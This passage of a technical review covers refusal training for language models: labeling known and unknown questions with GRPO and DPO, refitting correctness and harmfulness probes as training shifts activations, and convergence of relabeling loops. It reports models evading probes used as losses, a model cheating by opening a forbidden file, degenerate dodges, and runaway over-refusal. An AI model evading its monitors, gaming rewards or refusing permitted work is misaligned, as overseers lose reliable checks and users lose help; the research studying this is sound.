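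The refusal threshold may explain that difference better than how recently the labels were computed. DPO preferred a refusal only when all the sampled answers to a question were wrong, while GRPO encouraged refusal whenever most were wrong. Each repetition also added another round of training, and the paper doesn't specify whether each one recomputed the known/unknown labels or only sampled new responses. In mathematics, where the labels didn't depend on a refusal threshold, DPO and GRPO performed about equally when both updated at every step.

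### Noisy groups and silent groups

A group of eight responses gives only a rough estimate of what the model knows, and refusals make the estimate rougher. Suppose the model is right 40% of the time when it attempts a question, so it should learn to refuse under the ternary reward. If two of the eight responses are refusals and six are attempts, the update encourages refusal only 54% of the time. It discourages refusal 18% of the time and does neither 28% of the time. With six refusals and two attempts, the update encourages refusal only 36% of the time.

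These errors do less harm than errors in stored labels, which repeat on every pass through the data. Each affects only one update, because the model generates new answers the next time the question comes up. But the errors take several visits to average out, and a run that covers each question only twice is too short for that.

An unreliable check on the answers is worse, because its errors don't average out. When *TruthRL* replaced the language model that judged correctness with simple rules, the trained model gave almost no correct answers and refused about 96% of the questions. Such rules can reject correct answers written in an unexpected form. Every group then appears to contain mostly errors, so the reward encourages refusal on questions the model knows.

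Some groups give no signal at all. If all eight responses earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. For rewards with two values, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the share of such silent groups as

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

where $p$ is the chance of a correct answer. With eight answers, this is under 1% when $p$ is 0.5 but 43% when $p$ is 0.9 or 0.1. The same paper estimates how many samples a question needs. To get within 10% of the learning signal from a very large group, a developer needs about five samples when $p$ is 0.5, 14 when it is 0.1 and 26 when it is 0.05. These figures are for right and wrong answers only. With refusals, the share of silent groups is the chance that all the responses are right, all are wrong or all are refusals.

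The lack of a training signal is harmless when the model always answers correctly, but it is a problem when the model always answers wrongly or always refuses. If every answer is wrong, as happens with self-consistent errors, training doesn't push the model to refuse a question it clearly doesn't know. If every response is a refusal, training doesn't push the model to answer, even if it has since become able to. When the model refuses a question 95% of the time, all eight responses will be refusals in 66% of groups, and there is a 44% chance that it never attempts an answer over two visits to the question. A single correct answer among seven refusals gets a large advantage of 2.65, so the model can recover if it produces one.

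Training tends to make silent groups, in which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong, more common. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the model's output became much less varied in all their math runs except ordinary DPO, for which they couldn't measure the variety of the current model's responses. When they trained on math and instructions together, they had to skip roughly half of the math problems in each batch because their groups were silent.

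The usual remedy is dynamic sampling, which discards groups whose responses all receive the same reward and draws other questions in their place. *Where Groups Split* (2026) tries to predict which questions will produce mixed rewards. It makes this estimate once, then either keeps it fixed or combines it with newer measurements. The fixed estimate could become outdated. Both approaches save computing power, but neither helps with the questions it leaves out. If the model always refuses a question, a prompt that forces an answer would show whether it now knows the answer, but nobody appears to have combined such prompts with GRPO.

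Reinforcement learning can only reinforce refusals that the model produces. If the model refuses 1% of the time, 92% of groups of eight responses will contain no refusal. Prompting can help. *TruthRL* prompts the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and Llama already declined about 15% of the CRAG questions before training when given no retrieved text.

Results from related tasks suggest that starting with too little abstention can have lasting effects. *Mem-π* (2026) trains a model to either supply advice from memory to an AI agent or abstain. When the model initially abstained about half the time, its abstention rate settled within about 100 steps. When it almost never abstained at the start, the rate rose slowly to about 21% and never reached the level of the balanced start. *RULE* (2025), which trains models to refuse questions about material they are supposed to forget, found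 that reinforcement learning without prior refusal training left the model refusing too little.

A short round of supervised fine-tuning can get a model to start refusing. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) tests two versions of this on medical multiple-choice questions before applying GRPO with a ternary reward. One replaces a random 30% of the reference answers with "I don't know", and the other does so for the questions the base model got wrong. The second version uses single-pass labels, but only for the warm-up. If those labels go stale, the later reinforcement learning can correct for this, as long as the model still attempts the affected questions often enough.

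## Refitting a correctness probe as the model changes

GRPO keeps its signal current by sampling a group of answers to every question. Once fitted, a correctness probe needs less compute because it can score a question in a single pass through the model. But a developer fits the probe to the activations of one version of the model, and training changes those activations.

A linear probe's score is a weighted sum of the activations $h$ plus a bias:

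$$z(h) = w^\top h + b$$

A correctness probe's weights $w$ determine how it ranks questions, and its bias $b$ sets the cutoff between known (a positive score) and unknown. Training the model can make either one inaccurate. If all the scores shift by the same amount, the ranking stays the same and only the cutoff is wrong. If the direction in activation space that separates known from unknown questions changes, the ranking gets worse too.

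Much of the research on refitting concerns probes for harmful or dishonest text, not refusal of unknown questions. A positive score from these probes means the text is harmful or dishonest.

### Labels, rewards and losses

During training, a developer can use a probe as a source of labels, a reward or a loss. These uses put very different amounts of optimization pressure on the probe.

Training puts the least pressure on a probe that only assigns labels. The model trains only on the resulting answers and refusals, so it isn't rewarded for changing the probe's score. An and colleagues used their probe this way. Such a probe can still go out of date, but only because the model's activations drift.

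When the probe's score is the reward, reinforcement learning favors text that the probe scores highly. If a certain confident phrasing raises the score whether or not the answer is right, the model will learn to use that phrasing.

When the probe's score is used as a loss, the training software computes how every weight in the model affects the score and adjusts the weights to improve it. The score can then improve through changes in the model's activations, even if the model writes exactly the same text.

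Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, express the difference as two parts of a gradient. In simplified form, for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ and a cost $\rho(z)$ that rises with the probe's score:

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[\rho(z)] = \mathbb{E}\left[\rho(z)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y|x)\right] + \mathbb{E}\left[\rho'(z)\,\nabla_\theta z\right]$$

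The first term on the right side of the equation changes which responses the model writes, and the second changes a response's score without changing its text. A reward uses only the first term, while a loss on the activations adds the second.

In an invented example, a harmful response scores +2 and a harmless one −2, and the loss is zero for any score of −1 or lower. If training shifts all the activations by the same amount in the direction opposite to $w$, the scores can become −1 and −5. The loss is then zero, even though the gap between the two scores is still 4 and the text of the harmful response may be unchanged.

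A loss that pushes activations toward the probe's "correct" side is also wrong for refusal training, because it would make every question look known to the probe, even though the model should refuse unknown questions. A correctness probe is more naturally used for labels and rewards. Experiments with such losses are still useful as a worst case, since they show what happens to a probe under the strongest pressure.

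### Drift when nothing trains against the probe

*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) contains the closest test to one using known and unknown questions. It studies how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can teach a model to bluff. Its questions are either derivable or underivable, and a probe predicts which. The paper compares a frozen probe, fitted on the starting model, with one refitted at every checkpoint. Both are fitted on 70% of a set of 800 questions and tested on the rest.

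The probe was 99% accurate on one starting model. In the ten collapsed runs from that model, the frozen probe later gave derivable questions a mean score between +22 and +27 and underivable ones a mean between +2 and +13. A positive score means "derivable", so the old cutoff misclassified the average underivable question. The two means were still at least nine points apart in every run, and a new cutoff between them would have restored much of the lost accuracy without changing $w$. In six collapsed runs from another starting model, on which the probe was initially only 90% accurate, the frozen probe kept an AUROC of 0.895 to 0.953.

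In a small experiment by Fu and colleagues, a fixed judgment adapter's cutoff similarly became outdated before its ranking did. A developer whose old probe labels too many questions "known" should therefore try moving the cutoff before refitting the probe.

Drift can also be much worse, making a probe fail almost completely even when nothing is training against it. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) reports that probes matched to a model fell to nearly chance performance within 1,500 further training steps. The probes detected what content a text contained, not whether an answer was correct, and the training experiments used synthetic text and Pythia-160M, a 160-million-parameter model. The step count doesn't transfer to refusal training on a larger model, where the learning rate, data per step and number of trainable weights would all differ.

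The information was still in the activations, in a changed form. Dingeto recovered it without labels, using an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift). To apply the idea to a probe, a developer runs the same texts through the old model and the new one, so that each text gives a pair of activation vectors, and finds the matrix $A$ and shift $c$ that best satisfy

$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$$

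Substituting this into the probe formula gives

$$z = w^\top (A\,h_{\text{new}} + c) + b = (A^\top w)^\top h_{\text{new}} + (w^\top c + b)$$

which is again a linear probe, with new weights and a new bias. The map restored the probes' performance in all nine cases that Dingeto tested. Rotating the activations recovered only about half of what drift had taken away. Full recovery also required stretching or skewing them along roughly 16 to 64 directions. According to the same paper, Duan (2026) found the same drift, and the same remedy, in models with 2 billion and 7 billion parameters.

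Realignment is attractive for refusal training because it needs no reference answers, but it can preserve outdated scores when the property being probed changes. If the developer finds $A$ and $c$ by least squares, the realigned probe is identical to a new probe fitted to reproduce the old probe's scores from the new activations. A question that was unknown before training therefore still has a low target score, even if the model has since learned the answer.

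If the model's knowledge has changed on only a few questions, the realignment map mostly captures the general change in the activations, and a newly learned question may still stand out. If the model has improved on most questions, the map will treat the improvement as part of that general change, and the probe will miss it. Using too few texts is also a problem, because a probe on 4,096 activations has 4,097 adjustable numbers and can reproduce every old score exactly if there are fewer texts than that. Realignment can thus correct for drift in the activations but not for stale labels, and nobody appears to have tested it on correctness.

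### Training through harmfulness and honesty probes

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) has the most detailed comparison of frozen and refitted probes. Libon and colleagues used probes as a loss, with no examples of good behavior. For harmfulness, they trained Mistral 7B Instruct, which has no built-in moderation, and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct with its refusal behavior removed. For honesty, they trained the reasoning model Qwen3-14B.

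Each training step went as follows:

1. The model wrote responses to eight prompts of the undesired kind (harmful, or inviting a lie) and eight of the desired kind.
2. The probe scored the activations at every token of the responses.
3. The software computed the loss $\max(0, 1 + z)$ for each token, which is zero once the score reaches −1, and added a penalty for drifting from the original model on ordinary instructions. It then updated the model through the activations.
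4. Depending on the version of the experiment, the probe stayed frozen, continued training from its last weights, or started again from scratch.

The harmfulness runs lasted 50 steps and the honesty runs lasted 30. The runs that refitted their probes did so after every step. Each harmfulness refit used the same 750 harmful and 750 harmless texts, with their original labels but new activations. Libon and colleagues tested single linear probes and also groups of 16 probes on nonlinear features. A group flags a text if any of its probes does.

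With frozen probes, the loss fell to zero while the StrongREJECT score stayed above 0.40. StrongREJECT measures how much a response helps with a harmful request, on a scale from 0 to 1. The table gives the score of each run's best checkpoint on 40 separate prompts. That checkpoint was chosen using other prompts, from the checkpoints that kept at least 95% of the original model's general ability.

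| Model and probe | Before training | Frozen | Refitted from last weights | Refitted from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, one linear probe | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Mistral, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Llama, one linear probe | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.10 |
| Llama, 16 nonlinear probes | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.05 | 0.22 |

Refitting made a large difference, but the choice of starting weights made little. On Llama, continuing from the last weights did better with 16 probes and worse with one. These differences are probably noise, because in the paper's second evaluation of the same checkpoints on the same 40 prompts, some scores differed from the first by as much as 0.16. A single linear probe should also give similar results from either starting point. Its fitting problem has no separate local optima, so fitting leads toward the same solution if it runs long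 enough.

The two methods gave different results in at least one test, in which Libon and colleagues applied a technique that removes refusal behavior from a model. Harmfulness then changed by at most 0.07 in the models trained with continuously updated probes, but rose by 0.18 to 0.22 in three of the four models trained with probes refitted from scratch.

The frozen probe failed much as the invented example suggests. Its scores for harmful and harmless responses both fell, and the harmful scores crossed the cutoff while remaining separate from the harmless ones. The refitted probes followed the changing activations, and their weights turned by up to about 90 degrees, the angle at which the new direction shares no component with the old one.

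The models behaved less harmfully, but at the selected checkpoints with continuously updated probes, they explicitly refused in at most 1% of cases. When asked how to make a bomb, the Llama model gave a recipe for chicken fajitas, explaining that a "bomb" is a very tasty dish. Other responses only looked like instructions or broke down into repetition. The loss specifies what the activations should avoid but doesn't determine the wording of the response, so a developer who wants the model to say "I don't know" has to teach it that response separately.

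The change was also fragile. Fine-tuning on 400 ordinary, harmless conversations raised the harmfulness of one of the refitted Llama models from 0.09 to 0.83. The harmfulness of the standard Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12.

#### Honesty and later detection

MASK tests whether a model will contradict its own stated beliefs under pressure. Honesty on MASK rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with one linear probe per layer, to 0.70 with 16 nonlinear probes, and to 0.75 with 16 linear ones. The published honesty results cover only continuously updated probes, so they don't show whether frozen probes would have failed here too.

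The size of the gain is uncertain. Libon and colleagues used 100 MASK prompts and chose the best checkpoint on those same prompts, which favors checkpoints that scored well by chance. Each score has a standard error of nearly five percentage points, so the ranking of the three kinds of probe isn't reliable. MASK also measures honesty rather than factual correctness. A model that gives a wrong answer it believes counts as honest, but refusal training aims to prevent such answers.

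After training, Libon and colleagues fitted new linear probes to see whether harmfulness and dishonesty were still detectable. The new probes had an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.90 for harmfulness, compared with 0.88 and 0.89 for the original models, and 0.98 to 0.99 for dishonesty, compared with 0.99. This can't be credited to refitting the probe during training, because harmfulness was about as easy to detect after training against a frozen probe. On MASK itself, the new probes reached only 0.69 to 0.72, but probes on the original models were only slightly better, at 0.73.

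#### What carries over to correctness

The study supports refitting when a loss acts on a probe, but it refitted after every step, so the results don't show whether refitting every ten or 100 steps would have been enough. It also used the same labeled texts throughout. This works for harmfulness, which doesn't depend on the model processing the text, but known/unknown labels depend on what the model can answer. A correctness probe refitted on new activations with old labels would be trained to predict which questions the model could answer when the labels were made.

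Fel and colleagues did vary the interval, although in settings further from refusal. They trained an image model to classify birds without relying on the background by penalizing its use of the activation direction that represented the background. The model tended to start representing the background along a new direction, so they recomputed the direction at intervals. Recomputing it every 50 steps was often enough to track these changes, and it raised accuracy on the hardest group of images from about 85% to 95%. With longer intervals, the model's reliance on the background could increase again between updates.

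Very frequent updates had a different effect in a small artificial network, where Fel and colleagues completely removed the unwanted direction and repeatedly recomputed it. When they recomputed it every 20 steps or more, the network rebuilt the information in a form that a linear probe could detect. At intervals of ten steps or fewer, a linear probe found almost nothing, but a nonlinear one recovered the information nearly perfectly. This was a single run, and the network was under constant pressure to hide a feature it needed for its task. A correctness probe used only to assign labels does not create that pressure.

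### Rewards and frozen reference models

Fel and colleagues also tested whether the damage to a probe comes from using it in training or from sending a gradient through it. In one experiment, Qwen3.5-9B learned to solve arithmetic puzzles with GRPO. The target number was in a file that the model had been told not to open. Ordinary GRPO raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. Subtracting a probe's score from the reward nearly eliminated the cheating, whether or not a gradient passed through the score.

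After 150 updates with the gradient, however, the original probe's balanced accuracy had fallen from 98% to 57%, where 50% is chance. Without the gradient, it was still 87% to 90%. A new linear probe reached 97% or 98% in every case. Good behavior therefore doesn't prove that the original probe still works, so a developer needs to check the two separately.

Their harmfulness experiments, which reused the setting of Libon and colleagues, showed the same pattern. When training passed gradients through the probe, the original probe's AUROC fell from 0.87 to between 0.58 and 0.64 within 50 updates, whether or not the probe used in training was refitted during the run. When the same probe was used as a reward, its AUROC stayed at 0.84 to 0.86. These harmfulness results come from one run per setting.

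The fall in the frozen probes' AUROC means that training did more than shift all the activations together. A uniform shift would have made the cutoff wrong but left the AUROC unchanged, because AUROC measures only ranking.

A developer deciding whether to refit a probe should measure its accuracy on graded answers, because the angle by which a probe turns is a poor guide to whether it has failed. Fel and colleagues tracked the direction between the average activations of harmful and harmless answers. When training used a gradient through the probe, this direction turned by up to 62 degrees on Mistral and 58 on Llama. When training used a reward from a frozen copy of the model, it still turned by about 50 degrees on Mistral, yet the original probe kept an AUROC of 0.84. This is possible because if two groups lie a certain distance apart along $w$ and the line between them turns by 50 degrees,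 they are still 64% as far apart along $w$ as before.

#### Scoring with a model that doesn't change

A developer can avoid refitting by freezing both the probe and the model it reads. The model in training writes a response, a frozen copy of the starting model processes the text, and the probe scores the copy's activations. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) uses this arrangement to train a model that writes practice tasks for other models. The reward depends only on the task's text, so the model in training can't raise it by altering its own activations.

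For Mistral, Fel and colleagues compared this with two methods that read the current model:

| Method | Harmfulness | Harmless prompts answered | Original probe's AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.70 | 98% | 0.87 |
| Loss through a refitted probe | 0.16 | 98% | 0.64 |
| Reward from the current model, refitted | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |
| Reward from a frozen copy | 0.01 | 80% | 0.84 |

Freezing the copy made no visible difference here. Both rewards did better than the loss on harmfulness and kept the original probe usable, so the main benefit came from stopping the gradient. Both also made the model refuse many harmless prompts that sounded dangerous. The researchers considered only checkpoints that answered at least 80% of these prompts, and both rewards ended up at that limit. With longer training, the model began to produce long moralizing passages and repeated refusals, which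 the frozen copy scored as low in harmfulness. Freezing the copy prevents the model from lowering its score by manipulating the activations, but the model can still lower it by changing the text it writes.

A frozen copy has a more basic limitation when the probe measures correctness, because the copy's knowledge is frozen too. If the probe reads only the question, the copy produces the same activations every time, so the score never changes and is equivalent to a single-pass label. If the probe reads the question with the answer, the score can change as the answers improve, but it still depends on what the starting model knew. The probe may therefore mark a correct answer as wrong if the model learned it during training and the copy would have gotten it wrong. The developer has to choose between a copy that the model in training can't influence and one that is updated as the model learns.

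#### Features as rewards for factual claims

The closest application to factual correctness is in *Features as Rewards*, where Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma-3-12B-IT to retract or correct false claims in its own long answers. They are a different group from the one behind the self-consistency loop.

To fit the probes, the researchers had the model answer questions from a set of about 20,000 on subjects such as biology, law and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro picked out the factual claims and checked them with web searches. The researchers trained one probe to locate claims in the text and another to predict which were false. When the second probe flags a claim, the system prompts the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two more probes estimate whether a retraction or a correction has resolved the problem. The reward combines their scores with checks that the response is readable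 and on topic.

Prasad, Watts and colleagues fitted the probes on the starting model and did not refit them in any of the pipeline's four stages. During training, the reward probes run on the activations of the frozen starting model, not on those of the model being trained. At test time, the same probes can run on the trained model to choose the best of 32 possible corrections. The researchers justify this by noting that the two models share a starting point. The results of Fel and colleagues make this reuse plausible, since their original probe also stayed useful when no gradient had passed through it.

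The complete system reduced hallucinated claims by 58%. Ten of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in the first place, 13 from corrections that fixed a flagged claim, and 35 from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which improved the rest of the answer. The last two, which account for most of the reduction, require running the probes alongside the model.

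The experiment suggests that a frozen correctness probe can provide a useful reward for at least one training run. Each rewarded correction cost about 90 times less than checking it with Gemini. It is unknown whether refitting the probe would have improved the result. Retracting a claim resembles refusing a question, but the experiment doesn't test known/unknown labels or measure over-refusal.

### The dispute over training with probes

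Some researchers object to using probes in training. Mowshowitz (2025) calls it "the most forbidden technique", because a model trained against a detector may learn to evade it while the bad behavior continues, leaving developers without a reliable way to check the model. A LessWrong post, *goodfire and training on interpretability*, raises the same concern about Goodfire, the company behind both *Features as Rewards* and the experiments of Fel and colleagues, though its author is unsure whether Goodfire's approach avoids the problem. Nanda (2026) considers the subject reasonable to research, and Libon and colleagues agree with him that both the benefits and the risks need more experiments. So far, frozen probes have failed under a direct loss, as the critics predicted, but new probes could still detect the property afterward. These results come from short runs on fairly small models and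 can't rule out better-hidden evasion in longer runs. The objection is weakest when a probe only assigns labels, because training then doesn't directly reward changes in the probe's score.

### Refitting for correctness

No study among those discussed here refits a correctness probe repeatedly during refusal training. The following procedure combines their methods with the labeling steps from earlier sections:

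1. Set aside test questions that refusal training never uses. Add a sample of the training questions, since the model may process those differently after training on them.
2. Sample new answers to all of these questions from the current model, using a forced-answer prompt.
3. Grade the answers against the references and compute new correctness rates.
4. Run the current model on the questions again and record its activations. Use the same layer, token position and prompt that the probe will use for labeling.
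5. Test the old probe on the held-out questions, first with its old cutoff and then with the best new one.
6. If the ranking has become worse, fit a new probe on the other questions and compare it with the old one on the same held-out set.
7. Use the better probe to label the training questions.

Libon and colleagues needed only new activations and a new fit, since their texts and labels stayed valid. The extra steps matter most for a probe that takes only the question as input, because its target is whether the current model can answer. If the probe also takes an answer as input, old answers keep their grades. For example, a wrong birthplace is still wrong, though the model may no longer give it.

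The test set has to be large enough to detect a decline in AUROC. With 240 questions, half of them known, an AUROC of 0.80 has a standard error of about 0.03, so a fall to 0.77 could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions, the standard error is about 0.014. Testing both probes on the same questions makes the comparison more precise.

Refusal training also creates a problem for correctness probes that harmfulness probes don't have. Once a model has learned to refuse, its activations probably contain information about whether it is going to refuse, and a new probe may pick that up instead of information about what the model knows. Suppose a model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions and would get 60 of those right if forced to answer. It answers the other 600 and gets 480 right. A probe that detected only the decision to refuse would have an AUROC of 0.81, which looks respectable. But it would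 mark as "unknown" all 60 refused questions that the model could answer correctly, which are the ones that should be relabeled as known.

The remedy is to compute the AUROC separately for questions the model answers under the ordinary prompt and questions it refuses. In this example, the AUROC would be 0.50 in both groups, which would reveal the problem. Recording activations under the forced-answer prompt may also help, although nobody appears to have tested this.

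Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, describe a related problem with a correctness probe. They fitted it to activations from a separate pass in which the model judges its own answer to a math problem. Because the model's judgment is usually right, a probe fitted on correctness labels may detect whether the answer is correct or only whether the model believes it is, and the labels aren't enough to determine which. Either kind of probe would predict most errors, but one that tracks belief will miss confident mistakes. They did not train the model against the probe.

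Their results also suggest testing the probe at the cutoff the developer will use, because AUROC averages over all possible cutoffs. For Qwen2.5 on GSM8K, the AUROCs of the probe and of the model's own stated confidence weren't clearly different, but among the 5% of answers each ranked as most doubtful, the probe found 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. In refusal training, the equivalent check is to count how many questions fall on the wrong side of the known/unknown threshold.

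The questions used for refitting should come from the same sources as the questions to be labeled. When Gulati and Wunder moved a probe between GSM8K and MATH, its AUROC was lower than that of a probe fitted on the target dataset, for all three models and in both directions. Numerical precision and the length allowed for answers also changed with the dataset, so the different questions may not explain the whole drop in AUROC. Gulati and Wunder recommend validating the probe again after any change to the model, the data or the way the model generates answers, and every update in refusal training changes the model.

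## Whether the repeated loop settles

In every schedule that relabels more than once, the developer measures the model, trains it on the result, and then measures it again. The developer can stop relabeling if the labels stop changing, but more rounds may do harm if the labels drift toward refusal.

Write $L_t$ for the known/unknown labels of all the training questions in round $t$. Training on $L_t$ gives a new model, and relabeling with that model gives the next set of labels:

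$$L_{t+1} = \Phi(L_t)$$

A fixed point is a set of labels $L^*$ for which $\Phi(L^*) = L^*$. The model trained on those labels reproduces them, so another round leaves them unchanged.

The formula is exact only if every round restarts from $M_0$. When each round continues from the last model, the next labels also depend on that model's weights. A question's correctness rate could then rise from 0.40 to 0.48 in one round without changing its label, and cross the threshold in the next. Sampling noise also keeps some labels flipping, so in practice a loop has settled when no more labels change between rounds than when the developer labels the same model twice.

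The loop can settle on a bad result. If a model refuses every question and the developer counts refusals as not knowing, relabeling marks every question unknown. The next round then trains the model to refuse them all again, so the labels never change. If the developer labels by self-consistency instead, a question that the model always answers the same way is labeled "known" every time, even if the answer is wrong.

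### The theory of retraining on data the model influences

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect what they predict. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate to an applicant it considers likely to default, which makes default more likely. If the bank retrains its model on the outcomes, the new model changes the outcomes again.

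They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that results from using a model with weights $\theta$. Each round of retraining finds the weights with the lowest average loss $\ell$ on the data that the previous model produced:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_t)}\, \ell(z;\theta)$$

In refusal training, $z$ is a question with its training target and $\mathcal{D}(\theta_t)$ is the dataset after relabeling with the current model. Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining returns the same model. They prove that retraining converges to a single stable model if

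$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

- $\varepsilon$ is the sensitivity of the data, the most that the distribution can shift per unit of change in the weights.
- $\gamma$ measures strong convexity. The loss has to be bowl-shaped, with at least this much curvature everywhere, so that it has one lowest point.
- $\beta$ measures smoothness, the fastest that the slope of the loss can change as the weights or the data change.

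Changing the model shifts the data, and the shifted data changes the next model. A more strongly curved loss limits how far its minimum can move. Each round multiplies the distance between any two models by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. If this factor is 0.5, the distance to the stable model after five rounds is at most about 3% of its starting value. If the factor is 0.9, the limit is about 59%. If it is 1 or more, this bound no longer guarantees that the loop settles.

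Even when retraining converges, the stable model may not be the best one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the prediction. Each round of retraining replaces the weight $\theta$ with $\mu + \varepsilon\theta$, where $\mu$ is the part of the bias that doesn't depend on the model. With $\mu$ and $\varepsilon$ both set to 0.2, a model that starts at 0 moves to 0.2, 0.24 and 0.248 and settles at 0.25. The lowest loss is at 0.33, because a more extreme prediction makes the coin more predictable. Retraining doesn't reach 0.33 because it treats the data from the last round as fixed.

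They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss is strongly convex and the data aren't too sensitive. But "optimal" here means the lowest loss on data that the model itself has influenced. A model that refuses everything has almost no loss if all its labels say "unknown", so it would count as nearly optimal. A developer can use the theory to work out whether the loop settles, but only by checking the answers against an outside source can they find out whether the resulting model is useful.

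#### Which assumptions hold for language models

A neural network's loss isn't strongly convex, or bowl-shaped, in its weights, and many different sets of weights give the same outputs. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) instead assumes that the loss is strongly convex in the model's predictions, a condition better suited to neural networks. It also assumes a limit on how steeply the loss can change with the predictions. The usual logarithmic loss has no such limit, because its slope grows without bound as the probability of the correct target approaches zero.

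No study discussed here estimates the smoothness $\beta$ or the sensitivity $\varepsilon$ for refusal training. The hard threshold for labels is a reason to doubt that the sensitivity is low, since a correctness rate that moves from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the target from a refusal to an answer. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the data jump like this when the model crosses a threshold, and retraining alternates between two models forever. With thousands of questions spread over the full range of correctness rates, the jumps may average out. Weighting borderline questions lightly should also help, because a question then has little influence when its label flips.

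Perdomo and colleagues construct cases in which dropping any one of the three assumptions makes retraining fail to converge. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, also states that convergence isn't guaranteed without them. The theorem therefore can't establish whether refusal loops in language models converge or diverge.

The theory suggests that keeping part of the data fixed would make a loop more stable. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) analyzes retraining when only part of the data depends on the model. If a share $\alpha$ of the data stays fixed, the factor becomes $(1-\alpha)\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$. A loop with a factor of 1.2 would have no guarantee of settling, but fixing 25% of the data would lower the factor to 0.9. In refusal training, a developer could keep the original labels for some questions. Those labels can become wrong as the model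 changes, so the developer would have to accept some errors to gain stability.

### Runaway refusal

The following illustration uses invented numbers. At the start, 40% of the training questions have the label "unknown", and all the labels are right. Each round, refusal spreads to 10% of the remaining questions because they resemble the refused ones. If the developer relabels with an ordinary prompt and counts refusals as not knowing, the unknown share $u$ grows as follows:

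$$u_{t+1} = u_t + 0.1\,(1 - u_t), \qquad u_t = 1 - 0.6 \times 0.9^t$$

A forced-answer prompt keeps the label "known" on questions that the model has wrongly started to refuse, so the next round trains the model to answer them. The last column of the table assumes that one in five new refusals persists despite the prompt and that the developer counts it as not knowing.

| Rounds | Ordinary prompt | Forced-answer prompt | Forced-answer prompt, one in five refusals persists |
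|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 1 | 46% | 40% | 41% |
| 5 | 65% | 40% | 46% |
| 10 | 79% | 40% | 51% |
| 20 | 93% | 40% | 60% |

With the ordinary prompt, the distance to 100% is multiplied by 0.9 every round. The loop therefore converges, as in the theory, but to a model that refuses everything. The forced-answer labels stay at 40% unless the model loses knowledge. That can happen, since Zhu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary answers made Llama 3 less accurate on TriviaQA.

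A loop can also settle between these extremes without its labels being right. Suppose that, with the ordinary prompt, 5% of the questions labeled unknown return to "known" every round. The unknown share then settles at $0.1/(0.1+0.05)$, or 67%, whether it started at 40% or 10%. This level depends only on how fast refusals spread and disappear, not on what the model knows. A developer who saw the share level off at 67% might mistake it for the share of questions the model doesn't know.

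None of the studies discussed here ran this loop long enough to measure how quickly refusals spread. Refusals don't seem to grow steadily across the repeated DPO runs in *TruthRL*, since they rose in the third repetition and fell in the fourth.

### When wrong answers come to look known

Labels based on self-consistency can drift in the other direction, toward "known", because training on the most common answer makes the samples agree more often. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how a wrong answer that wins the majority vote becomes more frequent through training, then wins the next vote by a larger margin. The share of questions with a wrong majority rose sharply with difficulty, so the problem is worst on the questions where refusal is most needed.

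Sampling more answers doesn't help if the model prefers a wrong one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate two sources of error. The sample may miss the model's most likely answer, or that answer may be wrong. If a question has two possible answers and the model gives the right one 40% of the time, the majority is wrong in 68% of votes with five samples, 79% with 15 and about 95% with 63. More samples therefore make the label more stable but also more likely to be wrong. They conclude that a developer generally can't detect the second error without outside information, so their training method only tries to limit the damage from the first.

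He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove a convergence result for this kind of loop. If the majority answer to a question never changes and training keeps increasing its probability, they conclude that the probability converges to 1, so the model becomes certain of its initial majority answer, whether or not it is right. The assumptions are strong, and a probability that rises at every step could still level off below 1. But their experiments show the same tendency. In one, they trained a model on 25 math problems, one at a time, rewarding it for being confident. Its most likely answer switched between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, the model became surer of the answer it already preferred.

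#### How collapse develops

Several groups have run majority-vote training long enough to see it fail. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a set of about 17,400 math problems. At each step, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of 16 problems, and a solution earned a reward if its final answer matched the majority. Accuracy on separate test problems at first rose about as fast as in training with reference answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while agreement among the solutions jumped. By the end, the model wrote nearly random text followed by almost the same final answer to every problem.

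He et al. found the same rise and fall with Qwen3-1.7B-Base. They tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, number of samples and penalty for moving away from the original model, but performance eventually fell under nearly every setting. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. *Co-rewarding* (2025) reports that training collapsed on two math datasets with majority voting and with two other self-generated rewards. In one case, the model trained with majority voting produced correct reasoning but gave "0" as its final answer, which all the samples can easily agree on.

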